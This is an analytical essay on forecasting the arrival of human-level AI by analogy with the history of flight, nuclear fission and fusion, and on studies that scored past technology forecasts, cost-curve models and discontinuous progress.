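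Kokotajlo is much more confident that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough. Evolution would still have produced the brains we have, because a brain ten times as big would burn far more energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give a child many more chances to die. Natural selection was already testing millions of individuals, so it could easily accumulate clever refinements. And some of the complexity may be there to make animals want to survive and breed, rather than to make them more capable.

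If brains would look equally complicated whether AI was easy or hard to build, their complexity isn't evidence either way. This reasoning seems right, but it only removes an argument that AI is hard and gives no reason to think it is easy.

A sceptic can still argue from a particular property of the brain, but has to show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo's example is learning from little data. He sketches a good version of the argument, in which the most important jobs, such as managing a company or writing papers on AI theory, offer too little data for a slow learner, and researchers have spent decades failing to make machines learn as quickly as people. He wasn't persuaded, because in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible argument against aeroplanes from birds' energy efficiency or their control in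 the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and the control they did need took only a few years to develop.

### The Langley and Wright engines

The aeroplane that crashed in 1903 had by far the better engine. The table ranks engines by weight per horsepower, so a lower figure is better.

| Engine or muscle | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 |
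| The Wrights' minimum requirement (8 horsepower, 200 pounds) | 25 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 15 |
| Lightest petrol and gas engines, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 |
| Lightest steam engines, 1901 | 10 |
| Quail muscle during an emergency take-off | 4 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 |
| Hiram Maxim's steam engines, 1890s, without the boiler | 1.8 |

Charles Manly, Samuel Langley's assistant, built an engine that weighed 125 pounds and produced 52.4 horsepower. *Manly, The Engineer* (1939) reports that in 1900 experienced engine builders had called even 18 to 22 pounds per horsepower impossible. Manly's engine held the record for power-to-weight ratio until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture, or for 16 years, according to the 1939 paper. The Wrights' engine weighed 180 pounds and produced about 12 horsepower. With its pilot, Langley's aeroplane weighed about 16 pounds per horsepower, and the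 Wrights' about 62.

Langley concentrated on the engine and otherwise simply scaled up his unmanned models, as *Langley Aerodrome A* describes. The curator Peter Jakab explains in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* (2021) that the loads on an aircraft grow much faster than its size, so a frame that suited the model couldn't hold together at four times the size. The pilot would have steered with two small hand cranks, one for the rudder and one for the tail. *Making the Aerodrome Airworthy* adds that the pilot couldn't correct a roll, because Langley relied on the upward angle of the wings to keep the machine level.

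The Wrights had started with control. Hobbs writes in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that they saw it as the basic problem of flight and for years relied on gravity for power. They twisted the wings to correct a roll and tilted a small surface at the front to climb or dive. They also practised. Wilbur Wright worked out that Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot before them, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. He said nobody would think it safe to ride a bicycle through a crowded street after so little practice.

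The Wrights' wind tunnel measurements helped them design wings that needed less power and propellers that wasted less. *A Quick Comparison* gives their propellers 135 pounds of thrust from 12 horsepower, or 11 pounds per horsepower, compared with less than 9 for Langley's. But *1903 Engine* gives the Wrights only 90 pounds of thrust, which would reverse the comparison. A propeller produces more thrust when the aircraft is standing still, so the two figures may be for different conditions.

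Langley's failure proves that a powerful engine wasn't sufficient. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that more power makes it easier to find a design that works, because cruder designs will do. Kokotajlo himself wrote that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have flown with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

Later tests of Langley's machine fit that claim fairly well. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss strengthened its wings and tried again. With the old engine, which now gave only 35 horsepower, it couldn't stay up for more than five seconds. With an 80-horsepower engine it flew for miles, although its pilots could turn it by only a few degrees. Alberto Santos-Dumont had also made up for a clumsy design with power in 1906, when he flew 220 metres near Paris with an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights'.

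Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented. The French flights make this plausible, since someone else would probably have flown by about 1910 without the Wrights. But his milestone is less exact than it looks on the graph. *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output* reports that the highest output measured in bird muscle is about 400 watts per kilogram, in a quail escaping danger. The Wrights' engine produced about 110 watts per kilogram. The Wrights therefore flew well before their engine could match a bird's peak output, but at about the time it matched something closer to a bird's cruising output.

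### Whether anyone could have named the variable in advance

Half a century before the Wrights flew, a reader proposed almost the same test in a letter to Scientific American (*Flying*, 28 May 1853). The reader asked naturalists to measure how much power birds use in flight relative to their weight, and wrote that a machine with a lower ratio than a bird's "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air". The editor liked the idea but wanted a second test comparing a bird's food with a machine's fuel.

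The reader hoped to stop hopeless projects, not to predict a date. In the letter, the reader called a bird's ratio necessary but didn't claim that it was enough, so Langley's crash wouldn't have been a surprise. The editor's addition didn't matter at first, because the Wrights needed only enough petrol for a flight of 59 seconds. Their tank held 22 ounces, which was plenty for that but far less than they would have needed to match a migrating bird.

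Even as a minimum, the bird's ratio is only a rough guide, because the power an aircraft needs also depends on its shape. In level flight the power that does useful work equals the drag multiplied by the speed. Lift has to equal weight, so

power = weight × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag).

An aircraft that gets twice as much lift for the same drag needs half the power to carry the same weight at the same speed. The Wrights' glider of 1901 weighed 240 pounds with its pilot and met 40 pounds of resistance at 24 miles an hour, a lift-to-drag ratio of six. Overcoming that resistance would take between two and three horsepower. Wilbur Wright allowed for the weight of an engine and for other losses, and told an audience of engineers that September that a 100-pound engine producing 6 horsepower would probably be enough. He added that several builders had already made engines with half that weight per horsepower.

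The Wrights knew roughly how much power they needed two years before they flew, and they got the figure from testing a glider, not from the muscles of birds. The lecture also shows that they weren't waiting for lighter engines. Octave Chanute, who introduced it, said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. If they improved by the same percentage each year, they met the Wrights' requirement of 25 in about 1893. (Chanute didn't say whether his figures included the boiler.) So the lack of control may have held up flight for up to ten years, rather longer than Shorty's "few years" for the details.

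Still, a person in 1890 who plotted engine weights and expected flight within a decade or two of engines reaching bird-level power would have done better than almost any published forecaster. But this person would have needed a reason to choose engine power. Scientific American had blamed materials in 1869, Simon Newcomb thought flight would need a new metal or a new force, and Joseph Le Conte thought the limit was total weight. The 1853 letter looks far-sighted because engines did matter. If materials had held flight back until 1950, historians would quote the article about goose quills instead.

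### What corresponds to engine power in AI

Kokotajlo admits that his essay doesn't argue for size and training time as the key variables, and that he deliberately left both terms vague. This is probably the weakest part of the analogy. Engineers can use mechanics to explain why an aeroplane needs power and calculate how much, but there is no comparable formula for how much computation a machine needs to think as well as a person.

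The amount of computation the brain does is uncertain too. Measurements of bird muscle might differ by a factor of four, while Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of ten thousand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has objected that adding a second unknown makes things worse. Scene Wiki's *Moore's Law* summarizes his objection: we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, and there is little reason to expect the two amounts to be close. For example, telescopes form images much as eyes do but differ from them by many orders of magnitude.

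Shorty can answer that the amounts needn't be equal if more computation makes up for worse design. There is good reason to think it often does in AI, since larger networks generally perform better and researchers can use spare computing power to try out many designs automatically. It's unclear how much inefficiency this could make up for, and the computation needed might be more than anyone can afford.

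Nuclear fusion is the usual counterexample. The Sun shows that fusion can run for billions of years, and experimental reactors have long produced plasmas several times hotter than its core, but nobody has built a fusion power station. One reply is that the Sun is the wrong standard, because a reactor has to produce much more power for its size. The Sun's core gives off only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and makes up for this by being enormous. But if the brain also relies on something that engineers can't copy, then matching the brain's FLOP/s would be the wrong milestone for AI.

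A living cell is a harder case for Shorty. It builds copies of itself out of simple chemicals, and engineers would like a machine that does the same. Extra engine power could make up for a bad wing, but more precision in placing atoms couldn't make up for not knowing what to build, though it would help with the research.

Flight and human-level intelligence also differ in how often they evolved. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight independently, with quite different wings. This suggests that workable designs for flight are common and that an inventor had a fair chance of finding one. As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once, and because of the selection effect, that one case may be little evidence of how easy it is to produce.

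### Jobs for birds, and a trip to the Moon

In a 2022 satire, partly written by the language model GPT-3, Guzey complains that "artificial flight" has been a disappointment. After more than a century, no aeroplane can seize a goat and drop it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does. Guzey concludes that planes are decades away from "general flight" and that pigeons needn't worry about their jobs. The satire mocks critics who list things that people do and AI doesn't, and conclude that AI won't change much. Aeroplanes transformed war and trade without being able to do any of the things on Guzey's list.

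The satire makes a good point about impact, but it also weakens the case for using flight to predict human-level AI, because no machine can yet do the whole range of things a bird does about as well as a bird. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes this point seriously in an essay quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022). Planes are faster than birds and fly further, but people still can't take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree. Brooks accepts that AI needn't work as people do, but he thinks "a little more bird" would help, and notes that engineers added winglets to jets after studying how birds fly.

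This problem only partly applies to Kokotajlo's argument because he was mostly forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He said such AI could be worse than people at some things and vastly better at others, as aeroplanes are compared with birds. For human-level AI as defined here, the history of flight suggests that machines may be far ahead of people at many tasks for a long time while still failing at others.

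Brooks has also used flight to argue that human-level AI is very far off. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (December 2020) compares AI from 1956 to about 2010 with balloons, kites and gliders. It compares deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with the light engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expected deep learning to transform the world as aeroplanes had. But he wrote that reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. He argued that no improvement will get a winged aircraft there, because wings need air, and that somebody will have to invent the equivalent of the rocket.

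Nobody knows how hard it will be to build human-level AI, and Brooks illustrates this with gravity. If Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not reach orbit. The speed needed for a low orbit would also double, from about 8 to 16 kilometres a second. With the best chemical fuels, and ignoring air resistance, a rocket must weigh about 6 times its final weight at launch to reach 8 kilometres a second, and about 36 times to reach 16. Two hundred years ago, no one could have worked out whether chemical rockets could reach orbit from Earth. Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about intelligence.

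Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. He and Kokotajlo agree that deep learning resembles the aero engine. They disagree only about whether reaching human-level AI is like flying or like reaching the Moon, and the history of aviation cannot settle that. A reader commenting under the post points out a weakness in Brooks's version. There is only empty space between the highest aeroplane and the Moon, but there should be many useful partial successes between the AI of 2020 and a human mind. If so, researchers can learn from each one and may not need a single large advance.

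### Vision, walking and solar panels

Kokotajlo wanted someone to check whether flight was typical of machines with a natural model. A few other cases give mixed results.

Machine vision resembles flight. In 2005, Brooks's ambitions included a machine that could recognise objects as well as a toddler, according to Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*. Seven years later, a neural network won the main contest for labelling photographs by a wide margin. Its basic design dated from the 1980s. What was new was mostly a large collection of labelled pictures and two gaming graphics cards, which together did about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that to recognise objects, the cards had 3 to 30 times as much computing power as the brain uses for that task. That fraction is a guess, so even this rough match may be luck.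 Labelling photographs is also only part of what a toddler's eyes and brain can do.

Walking went differently because the difficulty was balance. Hydraulic machinery was stronger for its weight than human muscle long before robots could cross rough ground, so a forecast of walking robots based on power-to-weight ratio would have been decades too early. One of the robots Spinney describes, built at MIT, used the principles of simple machines that walk down a ramp without a motor, and it learned to control its steps. Brooks's other ambition in 2005, hands as skilful as a six-year-old's, has also taken longer than vision, and weak motors aren't the main reason.

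Solar cells outperformed most plants decades before they supplied much of the world's electricity. Most plants store only 1% or 2% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them. In 1954, Bell Labs demonstrated a cell that converted 6%, but solar power didn't supply 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015. The delay depended on the price of solar power, which nobody could have predicted by studying leaves.

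So people could use the natural model to predict well when a machine would be built if they had chosen the variable that was limiting it. That variable was roughly computing power for vision and engine power for flight. It was something else for walking and solar panels, which is much easier to see in hindsight.

### What AI progress in 2025 and 2026 adds

The largest AI training runs have now passed Shorty's milestone on most estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's range implies that thirty years of brain activity takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs reached the bottom of that range in the late 2010s and the top in about 2025. Because training compute grew so fast, four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain change the date by less than ten years. If the brain does 10²¹ FLOP/s, however, the largest runs are still four orders of magnitude short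 of the milestone.

Results since then support Shorty more than Longs. AI models still learn from trillions of words, while a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million by the age of twenty. They also lack most of the brain features that Longs lists. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science. In the best version of the argument from data, a slow learner couldn't do certain jobs, including writing papers on AI theory, and this result is close to that kind of work. At least for mathematics, learning from as little data as a human does now looks unnecessary, just as a bird's energy efficiency is unnecessary for flight.

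Managing a company was on the same list, but the evidence there is weaker. A computer can check a proof in seconds, so developers can train an AI model on millions of problems and check each attempt. A manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and can't make it again. If AI progress stalls on work of that kind, Longs will have been right that some of what people do requires learning from little data.

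The progress also counts against the empty space in Brooks's picture between the aeroplane and the Moon, because models have gained abilities steadily, with useful results at each stage. The progress doesn't refute his main claim, because he never said how to tell a rocket from a very good aeroplane. Many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Brooks could call some of those algorithms the beginnings of a rocket, while Kokotajlo could call them the details that Shorty expected people to work out in a few years.

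## Forecasts of other technologies and how they were scored

Besides flight, nuclear power provides two examples of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. A leading physicist dismissed getting power from atoms nine years before the first reactor ran. Fusion power, which comes from joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, was expected within twenty years of 1955, but nobody has built a fusion power station yet. Several researchers have also scored hundreds of old forecasts. This is harder than it sounds, but it is a better way to find out how often forecasters are right than looking at individual cases.

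### Fission: nine years from "moonshine" to a reactor

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons to think so. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and almost every proton missed because nuclei are tiny and repel protons. A hit could release far more energy than the proton had carried, but accelerating all the protons that missed took much more energy than the hits released.

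Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times and set out to find an exception. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would have reached about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

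Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would sustain one, and his early candidates were wrong. That same year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made heavier elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, in a sample they had treated the same way. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken in two. By the spring of 1939 teams in New York and Paris had found that the split released extra neutrons. Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

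In early 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility." When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent.

Rutherford was right about every process physicists knew in 1933, but he wrongly extended his conclusion to processes they hadn't discovered. Simon Newcomb had been more careful about this when he wrote about flight.

### Fusion: seventy years of forecasts

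Physicists had known since the 1930s that fusion powers the Sun. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to produce controlled fusion energy "within the next two decades". Recent progress gave him reason for optimism. Fission had gone from a bomb in 1945 to a reactor that generated electricity in 1951, and the United States had tested a fusion bomb in 1952.

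In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had produced fusion in a hot gas. His staff withdrew the claim within months because the neutrons they had detected came from a different process.

Fusion is difficult because nuclei repel one another. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. To make it react fast enough, a reactor has to heat it to over 100 million degrees and stop the heat from escaping. Physicists measure progress by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s they raised this product about ten-thousandfold, doubling it about every two years, a rate that compares well with computer chips in the same period. They still had no power station, because a power station also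 had requirements that this product doesn't measure.

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target containing a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than reached the target. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy equalled about 1% of the electricity used. An experiment in 2025 released 8.6 megajoules.

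ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, was originally due to start in 2016, but its managers' 2024 schedule has research beginning in 2034. The reactor would start using deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039, and even then it won't generate electricity. Private companies have promised much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has been aiming to switch on its test reactor in 2027 and to open a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s, and Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

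Some of the failed forecasts came with a condition that people forgot. In 1976 American planners published schedules for a demonstration fusion plant. They expected one around 1990 with maximum funding, around 2005 with moderate funding, and perhaps never with roughly level funding. Budgets fell in the 1980s, so the early dates were never really tested.

### What separated the two

In 1933 physicists needed one more discovery to build a fission reactor. Once they had made it, the rest was comparatively quick, because the first reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium that worked at room temperature. Money also helped, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

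The basic discoveries behind fusion had been made by 1955, but engineers still had to solve a long series of problems. They had to heat the fuel, confine it, keep the reaction going, find walls that could survive years of neutrons, breed tritium (which hardly exists in nature) and sell the electricity at a price somebody would pay. If six such problems each have an independent 80% chance of being solved on time, the project has a 26% chance of finishing on time. Some of the problems were also unknown at first. Nobody in 1955 knew how many ways a hot plasma could escape from a magnetic field.

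Fusion also had a natural example in the stars, while fission had none that anyone knew of. (Natural fission reactors had run in uranium deposits in Gabon about two billion years ago, but nobody found the traces until 1972.) People built fission power plants anyway, and they are still waiting for fusion power.

If human-level AI needs only one more idea, a confident forecast of "not for fifty years" could be proved wrong, as Rutherford's remark was. It might instead need a dozen separate advances, in which case fast progress on the best-known measure could continue for decades without producing it, as happened in fusion.

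### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the innovations had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as correct.

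The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no other field did much better than half. Albright credits steady trends in computing, where falling costs let more people experiment, which led to further improvements.

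Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) thinks they meant that nine in ten of the listed innovations would happen, because they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, and must have considered those on the main list likelier than that.

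A standard way to score probabilities is to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), square it and average over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each item 90% and 45 of them happened, their score is 0.45. Giving every item 50% would have scored 0.25, so a list can contain plenty of good ideas and still score worse than that.

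### Larger samples

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts, including the maturity of the technology and the type of publication, to see which affected accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time range made a significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert forecasts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, although the reason wasn't clear from the data.

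New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recounts that Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, extended it in 2012 from 310 forecasts to 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends and forecasts with short horizons again did better in the larger sample. But Mullins couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so most of the variation in their success had some other cause or was luck.

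A third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), covered only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, including forecasts about economics and population as well as technology. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. A forecast that named a single year counted as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's length before or after that year. By this rule, Bhabha's twenty-year forecast of 1955 would have succeeded if the event had happened between 1969 and 1981.

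About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The table leaves out 12 outliers and two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Right within the window | Happened at all | Average error in years, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Computer models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 |
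| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 |

Here the experts did worst at predicting whether something would happen, which is the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, and all of the qualitative trends came from one NASA report, so the comparison between methods is largely a comparison between a few documents. Some of RAND's experts also seem to have predicted things that already existed. They expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but American soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942.

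Mullins's test doesn't support her conclusion that every method beat a random guess, which she gives a 21% chance of success. The test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show this isn't evidence that the method is better. The experts' success rate was 17%, which is below the 21% for guessing, though the gap was small enough to be chance.

In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two US Army scientists, reported a more positive result for forecasts that various authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Expert assessors judged the forecasts quite accurate overall. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information were clearly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

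### Three novelists and a futurist

A study of famous futurists may select people who became famous because their predictions were right. To avoid this, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to examine Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their fiction. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of what they wrote, and graded each prediction for correctness and for how far it went beyond the conventional wisdom of its day.

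Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. The first three columns leave out ambiguous cases, and the last counts them as wrong.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult ones | All, with ambiguous cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 48% | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 58% | 40% |
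| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 6% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected vehicles to hover a foot or two off the road. Clarke suggested in 1960 that huge factories might be extracting metals from seawater with cheap fusion power before the end of the century.

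Asimov's 73% rests on 15 clear cases and leaves out eight ambiguous ones, so it is less impressive than it looks. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky thinks the record is good enough to justify taking careful long-range forecasts about AI seriously, though he had a stake in the answer because he had already been arguing that such forecasts are important.

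Accuracy scores for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, depend heavily on who does the scoring. Admirers say 86% of his predictions were right. A 2013 project that checked his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many right as wrong, and a follow-up on his predictions for 2019 found almost three wrong for every one right. A software engineer checked a list that one of the admirers had cited and scored it as 7% right.

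The same engineer graded other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Many of the predictions failed because the futurists assumed that exponential growth would continue or speed up, or rounded the evidence in their favor. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The engineer found much better records among people with deep knowledge of one industry, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, but had chosen these people from memory because their records seemed good.

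### Why the scores disagree

Much of the disagreement starts with vague wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Bhabha's forecast has the same problem. JET, a British-based experiment, released a burst of controlled fusion power in 1991, so a generous scorer could call him right but off by 16 years, while a strict one could say that he meant power stations and is still wrong.

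Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team could find counts only for other years, so they had to estimate the number for 2000.

Scorers then have to allow for how difficult each prediction was. Someone who predicts that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will be right but will deserve no credit. To score a forecast fairly, scorers need to compare it with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line through past data, but old studies almost never include one. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's 2018 study, wasn't convinced that its comparison with random guessing was an adequate substitute.

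He also points out that the forecasters had little reason to be careful, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range exercises later checked the forecasts. He concludes that we can learn very little from these records, which seems a bit too pessimistic. A hit rate of 45% or 7% means little unless we know the questions, but a pattern that appears under several scoring rules is more informative. For example, Albright's panel, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that information technology was easier to forecast than other technology.

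Forecasts about computers may have been more accurate because computing had long, steady trends to extrapolate, and because a new program doesn't need new roads or factories. They may also have been easier to make. "Pervasive business use of computers" was a fairly safe prediction in 1967, when large companies already had them.

The evidence on whether accuracy falls with longer horizons is more mixed. Fye and colleagues found that it does, and the long-range forecasts they studied did worse than a random guess. The 2018 study found no such decline, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts and 37% for forecasts of more than twenty years. But its scoring rule allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year forecast, so similar success rates don't mean the longer forecasts were as precise.

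The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran probably the most careful test, using political and economic questions. He fixed the answer options in advance so that he knew how well random guessing would do. His experts' accuracy fell towards chance over three to five years, though Muehlhauser notes that the fall was smaller than people who cite the result usually suggest.

### Cost curves and their errors

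Researchers can test a forecasting rule on old data instead of judging what past forecasters wrote. In 2016 two researchers at Oxford did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels. Their rule assumed that each technology's cost falls by a steady percentage a year, plus a random shock. For each past year, they forecast the following years' costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

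The forecasts go wrong in two ways. The shocks pile up, and the forecaster has only a rough estimate of the steady rate. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of typical size *K* and a rate estimated from *m* years of data, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost after *t* years is

*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

For example, a solar panel might cost £100 today after its cost fell 10% a year for twenty years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. The central forecast for ten years ahead is £35, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between £20 and £62. For twenty years ahead, the central forecast is £12, with the same chance of a cost between £5 and £31. The range widens relative to the central forecast, but the cost will almost certainly fall.

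The researchers' full model also allows one year's shock to carry over into the next. With that adjustment, the formula roughly predicted the spread of the actual errors across very different technologies. A forecaster can therefore say in advance how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be, which none of the experts in the scored collections could do. Related work found that forecasts are somewhat more accurate when they use the amount of a product made so far rather than the number of years passed, presumably because manufacturers learn by making things.

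Technologies improve at very different rates. Solar modules have become more than a thousand times cheaper since the 1950s, while the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a clear trend. Nuclear power hasn't become cheaper in the long run either, although in 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity "too cheap to meter". The first reactor ran four years after fission was discovered, but that fast development didn't indicate what nuclear power would later cost.

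This method works only for products that already exist and have a price. Forecasters can use it to predict the cost of a FLOP, but not the year when someone will know how to use those FLOP to build human-level AI.

### Sudden jumps

A forecaster who extends a trend will miss any sudden break in it. AI Impacts looked for such breaks in the history of technology and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Before 1919, ships held the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, and the record had been rising by about a quarter of a knot a year. The first non-stop flight was about 80 knots faster than the fastest liner, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years.

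Grace reports on 37 trends and finds ten events in which progress clearly jumped more than a century ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts (2015) later counted at least one jump of that size in 12 of 38 measures (32%). The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a loose upper limit on how often such jumps occur in similar technologies.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in technological progress. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a gain equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this, because it depended on a new source of energy and on a threshold, the minimum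 amount of material needed for a chain reaction. The cost of a given amount of destruction, however, shows no clear jump.

High-temperature superconductors also surprised experts who, like Rutherford, had based a limit on the mechanisms they knew. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists understood the standard theory to rule this out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, about 140 years ahead of the trend.

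People could have foreseen other jumps by tracking the right trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic crossing speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, and by then they were far faster than ships. Long-range missiles caused another jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Human-level AI could cause a similar jump in some measures, such as the share of jobs a machine can do alone, even if its underlying abilities improved smoothly.

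A jump doesn't have to be useful, either. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years. Many trends contain no large jump. For instance, the ratings of the best chess programs never moved more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

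### The missing failures

Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins report that forecasts are about as likely to be too early as too late. This apparent lack of optimistic bias depends on a selection effect, because researchers can calculate how many years a forecast missed by only if the event has happened.

Suppose forecasters predict that ten inventions will arrive in 2000. Two arrive in 1995, two arrive in 2005, and the other six still don't exist by 2018. The average timing error, which includes only the four that arrived, is zero, even though the other six forecasts were at least 18 years too early.

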